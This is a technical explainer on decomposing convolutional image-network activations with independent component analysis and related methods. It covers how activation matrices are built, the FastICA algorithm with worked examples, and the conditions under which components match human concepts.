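# Decomposing the activations of image networks with independent component analysis and locally linear embedding, and testing the components against human concepts

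## Image networks, their activations and human concepts

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. Engineers choose the layers and the training images, but nobody decides what the activations in the middle layers stand for, and a single image can produce a hundred thousand of them in one layer. Independent component analysis (ICA) and locally linear embedding (LLE) are general statistical methods that can reduce these activations to a few components without using labels. ICA looks for fixed weights that combine the activations into components that are as statistically independent of each other as possible. LLE looks for a few coordinates that preserve how each data point can be approximated by combining its nearest neighbours. Researchers who apply these methods to image networks hope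 that some components will correspond to human concepts, meaning properties that people can name and label in images, such as "striped", "wheel" or the angle of an edge.

### From an image to an activation matrix

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter is a block of weights that the network learned in training. At every position the layer multiplies the weights by the patch of input under the filter, adds up the products and a constant, and in most networks replaces a negative result with zero. If **q** is the list of input numbers in the patch, **w**ₖ the weights of filter *k* and *b*ₖ its constant, the output at that position is

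*a*ₖ = max(0, **w**ₖ · **q** + *b*ₖ).

An activation is the number a filter outputs at one position. The map of one filter's activations over all positions is a channel, though researchers often call it a "neuron", "unit" or "filter". A layer with *c* filters therefore outputs a block of height × width × *c* numbers. The last convolutional layer of VGG16, a much-studied classifier from 2014, has 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, which makes 100,352 activations per image. Because a filter's weights are the same at every position, the 512 numbers at one position can be compared directly with those at any other, in the same image or a different one. Each position can therefore be treated as a separate data point.

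ICA and LLE both need a table with one row per data point. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) describe a simple way to build one in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They ran *N* photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, through the classifier InceptionV1 as far as the layer they wanted to study. From each photograph they kept only the channel values at one random position. Stacking these rows gave an activation matrix with *N* rows and *c* columns, one per channel. They used a million images, but thought that far fewer would probably be enough. The method comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an interactive article that drew maps of such rows.

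Keeping a single position per image saves memory. At four bytes per number, a million rows of 512 channels take about 2 gigabytes, while all 196 positions of a 14 × 14 layer would take about 400 gigabytes. Using one position also avoids many near-duplicate rows, since neighbouring positions cover overlapping patches of the image. Dey and colleagues excluded the outermost ring of positions too, because filters there extend past the edge of the image and the activations partly reflect the padding.

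The sampling still loses spatial information. Each row describes one patch, which can be large in deep layers, but the matrix doesn't record where the patch was or what was next to it. Always taking the centre position would be worse. Dey and colleagues point out that this favours whatever tends to appear in the middle of images, which is where photographers put their subject. Sky, grass and floor would supply few rows, and a decomposition might return no component for sky even if the network has channels that respond strongly to it.

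Many studies instead average each channel over all positions. This gives one row per image and involves no random choice, but something that occupies only one of 196 positions has a weight of just 1/196 in the mean. Averaging also mixes the different things in an image, so the mean of a cat patch and a sofa patch may be a combination of values that no single patch produced.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, offer some evidence of what this blending does. For each of hundreds of labelled concepts, they learned two sets of weights over the channels of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One set was for marking the concept's location in the image, and the other was for deciding from averaged activations whether the concept appeared anywhere. In the location task, the concepts with the most similar weights to "dog" were "cat" and "horse", which look like dogs. In the averaged task, they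 were "muzzle" and "paw", which appear in the same pictures as dogs. This shift is in the direction one would expect from averaging, but averaging may not account for all of it, because the tasks also differed in other ways (for instance, the location task used thresholded activations).

Averaging is reasonable when the question concerns whole images. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) compare ICE, which decomposes the activations before averaging and can show where in the image a concept lies, with CRAFT, which decomposes them after averaging and loses the location.

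Activations sampled from a collection of images cannot represent kinds of image that the collection lacks, whatever the sampling method. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* lists this among the limits of its maps, which cover only the activations that the sampled images produce. A matrix of activations from holiday photographs, for example, will not yield a component for X-ray films, however well the network can process them.

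### Why researchers look beyond single channels

The obvious alternative to decomposing the activations is to study the channels one by one. This works for some channels, but others, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a channel in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property, they generated synthetic images that activate the channel as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property.

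In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) examined channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. The channel responds to digital clocks and to cauliflower. For each of the two classes, they measured how much every channel in the preceding layer contributed to the response. The two profiles had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where identical profiles would score 1. This is only just below the 0.5 cutoff they had chosen for calling a channel polysemantic, so it is weak evidence on its own. They got better evidence by splitting each polysemantic channel in the layer into two replacements and dividing its incoming connections between them. On images of the first class, the first replacement averaged 114% of the original activation and the second −9%. On images of the second class, the figures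 were −21% and 125%. The two responses of a polysemantic channel evidently come from largely separate inputs.

A single concept can also be spread over many channels. Fong and Vedaldi compared their learned combinations of channels with the best single channel for each concept, using images held back from training. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts at locating them and for 88.1% at detecting them. A combination can always copy the single channel by setting every other weight to zero, so the size of the gain matters more than whether there is one. For locating concepts, the gain was two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled images. For most categories of concept, detection kept improving until the combination had about 50 channels. The combinations failed mostly on concepts with very few training examples or very small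 objects.

Around 15% of the channels in AlexNet's first layer were the best single channel for 20 or more concepts. But there were more than ten concepts for every channel in that layer, so a good deal of sharing between concepts was unavoidable. Some of the sharing also makes sense. One later channel was shared by "sheep", "horse" and "cow", and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals, a single concept that had no label of its own.

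Two hypotheses could explain this. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed weighting of the channels. The activations **h** at a position are then approximately a sum, **h** ≈ Σ αᵢ**φ**ᵢ, where **φ**ᵢ is the direction of concept *i* and αᵢ is its strength at that position.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer encodes more concepts than it has channels. The concepts' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap a little, and each channel contributes to several of them.

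A layer that stored ten concepts along ten straight directions in 512 channels would satisfy the first hypothesis without any superposition, although some authors use the two names interchangeably. A polysemantic channel doesn't prove superposition, because, as Hesse and colleagues note, it could also arise when the network's concept directions don't coincide with its channels.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the linear idea in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They fed a network an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball and an image of both. The sum of the activations for the first two images came close to the activations for the third. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. The sample was small, and the network was a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence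 of patches. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internals of neural networks more broadly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, with well-documented exceptions. They consider superposition still unproven in large language models, where most of the recent work has taken place.

Both hypotheses matter for the choice of method. A method that returns directions may find concepts that are encoded as directions, but it may split a concept that lies along a curve into several pieces. If a layer with 512 channels encodes thousands of concepts, a method that returns at most 512 directions can't give each concept its own direction.

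### Principal component analysis as a yardstick

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest and simplest way to find directions in a table of numbers, and any more elaborate method ought to show what it adds. Take the activation matrix **A** and subtract from each column its mean. The *c* × *c* matrix **C** = **A**ᵀ**A** / *N* then holds the variance of every channel and the covariance of every pair. The first principal direction is the weighting of channels, of length one, along which the data vary most:

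**v**₁ = argmax **v**ᵀ**C** **v**, over all **v** with ‖**v**‖ = 1.

Each later direction maximises the same quantity while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of **C**, so **C** **v**ⱼ = λⱼ**v**ⱼ, and λⱼ is the variance along direction *j*. The value of component *j* for a row **a** of the centred matrix is **v**ⱼᵀ**a**. Rebuilding the matrix from the first *n* components gives the smallest total squared error possible with *n* directions.

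That guarantee concerns reconstruction and has little to do with whether the directions are meaningful. Fel and colleagues note that PCA can miss a concept that is present in every image of the sample, such as the dog's head in a set of dog photographs, because something constant contributes no variance. PCA also requires its directions to be perpendicular, but a network may not represent concepts that occur together, such as "striped" and "zebra", in perpendicular directions. When two directions carry equal variance, any rotation of the pair within their plane solves the problem equally well, so PCA does not determine a unique pair.

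This probably helps to explain a disagreement about whether PCA is stable. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, class it as stable, meaning that repeated runs give similar results. Fel and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images and found that the directions moved a lot. Their instability score for PCA on ResNet-50 was 0.38, against 0.14 for non-negative matrix factorisation. Both findings can be right, because PCA gives the same result for the same matrix, but where variances are close, a slightly different sample of images can change the directions a lot.

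Two other methods serve as comparisons for ICA and LLE. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the activation matrix as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries, so its components can add up but never cancel. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which may have many more entries than the layer has channels.

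### Three questions about a component

Suppose one of these methods returns a component, and the images with the highest values on it all seem to show wheels. To conclude that the network has a wheel detector, we would have to show that the component exists in the data, that it matches a human concept, and that the network uses it. Each of these needs different evidence.

A method can return a component that doesn't reflect any interesting structure in the data. PCA, for example, will return 512 directions from a 512-column table of random noise. It is stronger evidence if the same component appears again in a new sample of images. If the images are artificial and their factors (the properties varied to make them) were recorded, researchers can compare the component with those factors directly.

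A component can pass that test and still correspond to nothing people had a word for. Olah and colleagues found channels in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse, blurry content on the other. They had not expected such channels, but in hindsight these made sense as a cue for the boundary of an object against an out-of-focus background. Only labels or human judgement can establish that a component matches a concept, and standard measures of a decomposition's quality are a poor substitute for either. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on sparse autoencoders for vision transformers. They scored each component by how well a language model could predict its values on new image patches from a short verbal description. The standard measures, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, correlated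 neither with that score nor with one another.

A component can vary a great deal and track wheels perfectly without affecting the network's output. The next layer's weights form a matrix **W**, which acts on the activations **h** of the patch beneath it. If **v** is a direction with **W** **v** = 0, then **W**(**h** + *t***v**) = **W** **h** for every *t*, so the next layer computes the same thing however strong the component along **v** is. If the next layer is the only route forward, the component has no effect on the output. This is why Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive, and why Fel and colleagues treat finding a concept and measuring its importance as two separate steps.

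The most direct way to test whether a network uses a component is to change the component inside the network and measure the effect on the output. This is straightforward for a PCA or ICA component because each has a direction that one can add to the activations or subtract from them. An LLE coordinate generally has no such direction, so the same experiment is much harder to set up.

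## How independent component analysis works on activations

Independent component analysis grew out of the problem of separating overlapping sounds. If two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices, and the task is to recover each voice without knowing the weights. In *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, Comon (1994) defined the general method as a search for the linear transformation that makes the outputs as statistically independent as possible. He saw it as an extension of PCA, which removes correlations but not subtler kinds of dependence. When the method is applied to an image network, each channel's activations are treated like a microphone's recording, and researchers hope that the recovered components correspond to concepts.

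### The mixing model

Let **a** be a row of the activation matrix after subtracting each channel's mean. ICA assumes that

**a** = *s*₁**d**₁ + *s*₂**d**₂ + … + *s*ₙ**d**ₙ.

Each *s*ᵢ is a source, a number that varies from one image patch to the next, and **d**ᵢ is the fixed pattern it adds across the channels. Both are unknown. The equation has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, but ICA also assumes that the sources are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. Basic ICA allows no more sources than channels and has no noise term.

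Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate this with a pair of numbers that is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The two numbers are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever the first is 1 the second has to be 0.

If the model holds and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, independent outputs must match the true sources up to order and scale. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) extended this guarantee to the embeddings of image models. If the model doesn't hold, the algorithm still returns an answer. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that ICA then amounts to projection pursuit, an older technique that looks for the views of a dataset in which it appears least Gaussian. These views may be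 interesting, but they don't necessarily correspond to anything that produced the data.

### Centring, PCA and whitening

The first step, centring, is the same as in PCA. The list of channel means, **m**, is needed later to turn components back into activations.

The second step is PCA itself, from which the analyst keeps the *n* directions **v**ⱼ with the largest variances λⱼ.

The third step, whitening, divides each principal component by its standard deviation:

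*z*ⱼ = **v**ⱼᵀ**a** / √λⱼ.

The new variables are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. If the sources also have variance 1, **z** is a rotation of the sources, possibly with a reflection. An unrestricted mixing matrix for 512 sources has 262,144 free entries, but a rotation has only 130,816 degrees of freedom. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore describe whitening as solving half of the problem.

The other half needs different information. Every rotation of whitened data is also white, so variances and correlations can't tell one rotation from another.

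### Rotating towards non-Gaussian outputs

ICA chooses the rotation that makes the outputs' distributions least Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. An output that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than one that contains a single source, so the least Gaussian outputs are the best candidates for the sources. The method fails when the sources are Gaussian, because whitened Gaussian data looks the same from every angle.

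The simplest measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis. For an output *y* with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

kurt(*y*) = E[*y*⁴] − 3,

where E stands for the average over the data. A Gaussian variable scores 0. Variables that stay near zero most of the time and occasionally take a large value have positive kurtosis, while flat or two-valued distributions tend to have negative kurtosis. ICA usually maximises the absolute value, so either kind of departure counts.

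Kurtosis favours rare concepts. If a concept is either present or absent and occurs in a fraction *p* of patches, its excess kurtosis is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 6. This is −2 for a concept in half of the patches and about 95 for one in 1% of them. At a frequency of about 21% it is zero, so a search based on kurtosis would miss the concept completely, even though a two-valued variable is nothing like a bell curve.

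Kurtosis is also very sensitive to outliers. If an output is almost constant except on one row out of *N*, its kurtosis is close to *N*. An output that responds to a single unusual patch in a million could therefore look like the best component in the layer.

Negentropy is a better measure in theory. Entropy, H(*y*), measures how spread out and unpredictable a variable is, and among all variables with the same variance the Gaussian has the most. Negentropy is the shortfall,

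*J*(*y*) = H(*y*_Gauss) − H(*y*),

where *y*_Gauss is a Gaussian variable with the same variance as *y*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if *y* is Gaussian. Negentropy also ties the search for non-Gaussian outputs to the original aim of independence. Mutual information measures all the dependence among a set of variables, and for whitened, rotated outputs it equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Making the outputs less Gaussian in total is then the same as making them less dependent. Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, showed more generally that mutual information under linear transformations splits into a term for correlation and a term for non-Gaussianity. Whitening takes care of the first term, and the rotation works on the second.

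Computing negentropy exactly requires the full probability density of *y*, which is hard to estimate. Programs therefore approximate negentropy with the squared difference between E[*G*(*y*)] and its value for a Gaussian variable, for some function *G*. If *G*(*u*) = *u*⁴, the approximation depends on kurtosis. The function log cosh *u* grows much more slowly, so outliers have less influence.

### The FastICA update

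FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, finds the rotation by repeating a short calculation. It starts from a random vector **r** of length 1 in the whitened space and computes the output **r**ᵀ**z** for every row. With *g* as the derivative of *G* and *g*′ as the derivative of *g*, it then replaces **r**:

**r** ← E[**z** *g*(**r**ᵀ**z**)] − E[*g*′(**r**ᵀ**z**)] **r**, followed by **r** ← **r** / ‖**r**‖.

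For *G* = log cosh, *g* is tanh and *g*′ is 1 − tanh². The first term is an average of the rows, each weighted by a function of its current output. The second comes from Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope and so needs far fewer steps than gradient ascent. Hyvärinen and Oja simplify the Newton step by approximating E[**zz**ᵀ*g*′] as E[**zz**ᵀ]E[*g*′]. The resulting update has no step size to tune. The loop ends when the old and new vectors lie along the same line.

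Each vector gives one component, so to find several, the algorithm has to stop the vectors from converging on the same one. The deflation scheme finds components one at a time and, after each update, subtracts the new vector's projections onto the vectors already found. The symmetric scheme updates all the vectors together, stacks them as the rows of a matrix **R**, and makes them perpendicular again with **R** ← (**RR**ᵀ)^(−1/2)**R**. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) recommends the symmetric scheme in most cases, because under deflation the errors in early components accumulate in later ones. It also suggests tanh as the default for *g*.

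### An example with two concepts

Suppose a layer has two channels and the images contain two independent concepts, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first channel records 2*s*₁ + *s*₂ and the second *s*₁ + 2*s*₂. (These activations can be negative, so imagine them before the step that sets negative values to zero.) There are four possible rows:

| *s*₁, *s*₂ | Two channels | Whitened principal components | After the ICA rotation |
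|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 3, 3 | √2, 0 | +1, +1 |
| +1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, √2 | +1, −1 |
| −1, +1 | −1, 1 | 0, −√2 | −1, +1 |
| −1, −1 | −3, −3 | −√2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each channel has variance 4 + 1 = 5, and the covariance between them is 2 + 2 = 4, so the covariance matrix is [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with variance 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with variance 1. The first principal component is proportional to *s*₁ + *s*₂ and the second to *s*₁ − *s*₂, so PCA does not recover either concept on its own.

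After whitening, the components are *z*₁ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and *z*₂ = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2. Their four possible pairs of values form the same pattern as Hyvärinen and Oja's uncorrelated but dependent pair, stretched by √2. Each component equals 0 half the time and ±√2 otherwise, so E[*z*⁴] = 4 × ½ = 2 and the excess kurtosis is −1. Along *s*₁ or *s*₂ the fourth power is always 1, so the excess kurtosis is −2. An output at angle θ from *s*₁ is cos θ *s*₁ + sin θ *s*₂ and has excess kurtosis −2 + sin² 2θ. The absolute value is greatest when the output is one of the concepts and smallest at 45 degrees, where the PCA axes lie. ICA therefore turns the axes by 45 degrees and recovers both concepts.

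The example also shows why FastICA is fast. In the kurtosis version, where *g*(*u*) = *u*³, one update to an output α*s*₁ + β*s*₂ changes α to −2α³ and β to −2β³ before rescaling, so the ratio β/α is cubed each time. A ratio of 0.8 falls to 0.51, then 0.13, then 0.002. Because α and β both change sign at every step, the stopping rule compares the lines the vectors lie on and ignores which way they point. If α exactly equalled β at the start, the ratio would stay at 1, but a random start has practically no chance of this.

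### What the output leaves undetermined

The model fixes only the product *s*ᵢ**d**ᵢ of each source and its pattern. Doubling the source and halving the pattern leaves the data unchanged, as does reversing the signs of both. Scale and sign are therefore arbitrary, and programs normally set each source's variance to 1. The terms of a sum can come in any order, so the numbering of the components is also arbitrary, unlike in PCA.

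Because the scale is fixed, the length of **d**ᵢ, not the component's values, shows how strongly a component drives the layer. In the example, the two patterns are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each has squared length 5, and together they account for the total variance of 10. Sorting components by ‖**d**ᵢ‖² gives an order similar to PCA's.

Dey and colleagues interpret the positive and negative ends of an ICA component as opposite concepts, and values near zero as the average activation. This interpretation suits a property with two real extremes, such as whether an edge goes from dark to light or from light to dark, but it is misleading for a concept that is usually absent. For example, if wheels appear in 1% of patches, a wheel component with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 takes the value 10 when a wheel is present and −0.1 when it is absent, so a negative value just means "no wheel". Because the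 sign is arbitrary, the program may also return the component with its sign flipped, so that wheels score −10.

The two ends of a component therefore need separate inspection. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to language models and gave each side of a component its own label. When a pattern was unclear, they also looked at examples from the middle of the range, near zero and on the opposite side, so that the label didn't rest on the most extreme cases alone. The same routine would work for image patches if the researcher has recorded which image and position each row came from.

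### From a component back to an activation vector

An ICA component comes with two sets of channel weights. One set computes the component's value from an activation vector, and the other is the pattern that the component adds to the channels. Liu and Han call them the reading map and the writing map. In terms of the earlier steps, with *r*ᵢⱼ as the entries of **R**, they are

reading weights: **u**ᵢ = Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ **v**ⱼ / √λⱼ

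writing direction: **d**ᵢ = Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ √λⱼ **v**ⱼ.

A component's reading weights and writing direction point the same way in PCA, but usually not in ICA. For *s*₁ in the example, the reading weights are (2/3, −1/3) and the writing direction is (2, 1). The negative weight cancels the contribution of *s*₂, which also raises both channels.

The way to strengthen a concept inside a network is to add its writing direction. In the example, adding (2, 1) raises *s*₁ by 1 and leaves *s*₂ unchanged. Adding (2, −1), which is parallel to the reading weights for *s*₁, raises *s*₁ by 5/3 but also lowers *s*₂ by 4/3, so an experimenter could easily attribute the effect of one concept to the other.

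Multiplying each component value *y*ᵢ by its writing direction **d**ᵢ, summing the results and adding the means **m** gives back an activation vector: **m** + Σ *y*ᵢ**d**ᵢ. One can study a single component by setting all the others to zero and varying its value. If PCA has discarded some directions, the rebuilt vector has only average values along them.

Dey and colleagues used this method to draw pictures of components. They took evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values observed for a component and converted each to an activation vector. For each vector, they adjusted a synthetic image until the network's activations matched it. They measured the match by the cosine similarity between the target vector and the activations, averaged over all positions in the layer. Matching the target at a single position gave pictures that were harder to interpret. They also built the image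 from waves of different frequencies, because adjusting its pixels directly gave something resembling noise.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so without the means, every positive value of a component would give a target pointing the same way, and therefore the same picture. Adding the means makes the target shift gradually from the average activation towards the component's own pattern as the value increases. The intermediate pictures can still mislead, because some may correspond to values that no real patch produces. For the concept that takes only the values −0.1 and 10, evenly spaced points would include 3 and 6.

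### How many components to keep

Dropping principal components before running ICA can limit what ICA finds. Hyvärinen and colleagues say the usual practice is to keep the smallest number of components that explains enough of the variance, for instance 90%, though people often choose the number by trial and error. In the two-concept example, the first principal component has variance 9 out of a total of 10, so it meets the 90% target by itself. Dropping the second leaves only the sum of the concepts, and no rotation can then separate them.

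Keeping too many dimensions after PCA can make ICA overfit. Hyvärinen and colleagues report a simulation with three spiky source signals of 500 points each, mixed into 500 recordings with a little noise. When PCA had reduced the recordings to 3 dimensions, ICA recovered all three sources. With 50 dimensions it still recovered them, but they were noisier. With 400 it returned artificial signals that were almost zero apart from a single spike. When there are nearly as many dimensions as data points, some weighting of the dimensions can isolate almost any single point, and the resulting signal has very high kurtosis. Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, also recommend PCA before ICA on image pixels, to make ICA less likely to fit noise.

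A matrix with a million rows and 512 columns is far from that extreme, but the number of rows can overstate the effective sample size. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that if every data point appears *k* times consecutively, the sample is effectively *k* times smaller. Taking all 196 positions from each image would nearly repeat data points in areas of sky or grass, and ICA might then return components that respond to a single photograph. A quick check is to count how many different images supply a component's highest values.

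Whitening divides by √λⱼ, which magnifies directions with very little variance. A channel that never activates in the sample gives λ = 0 and must be removed before whitening. For the remaining low-variance directions, it is probably safest to try several cut-offs and see which components persist.

### Activations that cannot be negative

ReLU, the step that sets negative outputs to zero, breaks the linear model even if the concepts were mixed linearly just before it. In the two-concept example, ReLU changes the four rows to (3, 3), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and no weighted sum of these channels, even with a constant added, reproduces *s*₁ exactly. If kurtosis-based ICA estimates both components together, the first still has a correlation of about 0.95 with *s*₁ and the correct sign in all four cases, but its values are 1.21, 0.70, −1.30 and −0.60 instead of +1 and −1. Researchers can avoid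 this distortion by recording activations before ReLU, but the next layer never receives those values.

ReLU also affects reconstruction. A reconstructed vector **m** + *y***d** can have negative entries, but activations after ReLU are never negative, so a synthetic image can only approximate such a target. Non-negative matrix factorisation avoids this problem because its factors cannot be negative. On the other hand, ICA needs non-Gaussian variables, and variables that are often zero and sometimes large are far from Gaussian. Lu (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs*, measured the kurtosis of all 1,000 outputs of an ImageNet classifier over the training images and found it positive for every one. These outputs were the final class scores, so the finding doesn't establish the same for hidden layers.

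### Restarts, sample size and convergence

Unlike PCA, FastICA starts from random vectors and may give different components for the same matrix, so a single run is weak evidence for a component. Running it from several random starts shows which components recur. Components are matched across runs by the absolute correlation between their values, since their order and sign can differ. Those that appear in only one run are poor candidates for interpretation.

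FastICA has more trouble getting started from a random direction as the number of dimensions grows. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, studied artificial data with one non-Gaussian direction hidden among *n* − 1 Gaussian ones. They proved that FastICA needs on the order of *n*⁴ samples to find this direction from a random start, although other efficient algorithms can find it with about *n*². A rough calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. A random vector overlaps with the hidden direction by about 1/√*n*. One update cubes the overlap, as in the two-concept example, leaving a signal of about *n*^(−3/2). Averaging over *N* rows adds a random error of length about √(*n*/*N*), so the signal stands out only once *N* reaches about *n*⁴. In their simulations with *n*² samples, the estimate never rose above chance.

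Taken literally, the theorem implies that a million rows would be enough for about 31 dimensions, while 512 dimensions would need some 69 billion. But it describes how the requirement grows, not the exact number, and real images are more favourable than this artificial case. On patches of ImageNet photographs, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA still got stuck when the number of samples was proportional to *n*, but succeeded when it grew as *n*². They attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of real images. A million rows is above *n*² for a layer with 512 channels, so a full decomposition is plausible, but components that are only slightly non-Gaussian may still be missed.

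FastICA uses every row of the data in every update. Lu considered this impractical for large datasets and switched to a gradient version that processes 500 images at a time, after reducing the 1,000 outputs to 200 dimensions. Liu and Han kept FastICA and ran it on a million activation vectors per layer, using a graphics processor.

Liu and Han's main difficulty was convergence. The standard rule accepts a run only when every component has stopped changing, so one oscillating component can cause a run to be rejected even if hundreds of others are stable. With raw activations, runs converged for only 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Scaling each row to length 1 before centring raised the number to 8, and accepting a run once 95% of its components had stabilised raised it to 10. For layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again.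 Rows of very large magnitude are a known problem in language models, so scaling may help less with image networks. Scaling also discards the overall strength of the response at each position, which could matter if a concept shows up mainly as a stronger response.

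## When independent components recover the true factors

ICA returns components for any activation matrix, but only under certain conditions must they match the factors that really varied when the images were made. Leemann and colleagues spelled out these conditions for concept discovery. In their setup, some process, such as a renderer or a camera pointed at the world, turns a list of factor values **s** into an image. The network turns the image into activations **a**, and a decomposition method multiplies these by a matrix **M** that has one row of weights per component. The factors are identifiable if the method must return

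**Ma** = **PΛs**

for every image, where **P** only changes the order of the factors and **Λ** only rescales them.

### What PCA and ICA each require

Both theorems assume that the network encodes the factors linearly, **a** = **Ds**, and that it has as many channels as there are factors. The other requirements differ:

| | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | uncorrelated, with unequal variances | independent, at most one Gaussian |
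| Directions in the network | perpendicular, all of length one | any, as long as **D** is invertible |
| What the method looks for | perpendicular directions with uncorrelated outputs | directions with independent outputs |
| What stays unknown | order and sign | order and scale |

PCA makes the strong assumption that concept directions are perpendicular. In the earlier two-concept example, the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) were only 37 degrees apart, and PCA returned the sum and difference of the concepts. Leemann and colleagues examined the angles between such directions in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (an embedding) and rebuilds the image from it. They changed one factor of a synthetic scene at a time and recorded how the embedding moved. Each of the six factors had a nearly fixed direction, but some of the directions were not perpendicular.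 This supports the linear assumption in that model but is evidence against PCA's assumption of perpendicular directions.

ICA allows any angle between the factors' directions, but two factors must not share the same direction. If a network encoded "striped" and "zebra" along the same direction, their effects would add up, and no weighting of the channels could separate them.

The condition on Gaussian factors rests on Darmois's theorem that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. If two ICA components both contained some of a non-Gaussian wheel factor, they couldn't be independent, so the wheel factor must appear in only one component. A single Gaussian factor can still be recovered because there is no other Gaussian factor for it to mix with. With two Gaussian factors, as *Foundations of Independent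 Component Analysis* (2026) points out, every rotation of the pair fits the data equally well. The non-Gaussian factors are still identifiable.

Linearity matters because independence is a weak constraint when nonlinear transformations are allowed. For example, if a point's two coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, its distance from the centre and its angle are also independent. A nonlinear method therefore couldn't use independence alone to choose between the two pairs.

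*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general result that covers ICA and several other methods. If two models explain the same activations, some transformation turns the concepts of one into those of the other. That transformation must keep both the concepts' distribution and the encoding within the classes the analyst assumed. The concepts are identifiable if only harmless transformations, such as reordering, meet both requirements. In ICA with variances fixed at 1, the linear encoding allows the transformation to be any invertible matrix. Independence narrows this to rotations and reflections, and non-Gaussianity leaves only changes of order and sign.

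### Correlated concepts

When ICA whitens and then rotates the activations, its components are always uncorrelated, so two concepts with a correlation of 0.8 cannot both be components. Suppose both concepts have mean 0 and variance 1, and one component equals the first concept, *s*₁. The closest another component can be to the second concept, *s*₂, is (*s*₂ − 0.8*s*₁)/0.6, which has a correlation of only 0.6 with *s*₂. No uncorrelated pair can have correlations above 0.89 with both concepts. The pair reaches that limit when the two components share the error equally, and each then has a correlation of 0.45 with the other's concept.

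A different ICA algorithm would not help when the true factors are correlated, since independent variables are always uncorrelated. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that factors remain identifiable under a weaker condition, that knowing the value of one never changes the expected value of another, but this condition also rules out correlation.

Leemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a traffic light at night, which a ResNet-50 classified as a jack-o'-lantern. Most jack-o'-lantern photographs have dark backgrounds, and the network had learned to associate darkness with the class. The original analysis used single units in the last layer as concepts and described them in words. One unit, labelled "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires", responded to very dark images. Its activation multiplied by its weights added 0.46 to the jack-o'-lantern score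 and 0.29 to the traffic-light score. If a decomposition had returned a component that mixed darkness with pumpkins, an engineer could not have told which of the two caused the mistake. A sample of images in which darkness and jack-o'-lanterns were uncorrelated would avoid this, but choosing such a sample requires labels for both concepts.

### Gradients as a substitute for independence

Leemann and colleagues propose two methods that rely on how each factor changes the image and make no assumption about how the factors are distributed.

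Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that small changes in different factors affect different pixels. In a picture of a bird, changing the wing colour affects only pixels in the wing, and changing the head colour affects only pixels in the head. The pixels each factor affects can differ between images. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allows the affected pixels to overlap and requires only that the vectors of pixel changes, one per factor, be perpendicular.

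We can easily compute the network's gradients, which show how each activation responds to each pixel, but we cannot differentiate the process that produced a photograph. Leemann and colleagues assume that the network encodes the factors linearly and does not respond to image changes that the factors could not produce. The gradients of the correct components then correspond to the effects of the factors. DMA therefore looks for components that respond to separate sets of pixels, and IMA looks for components with perpendicular gradients.

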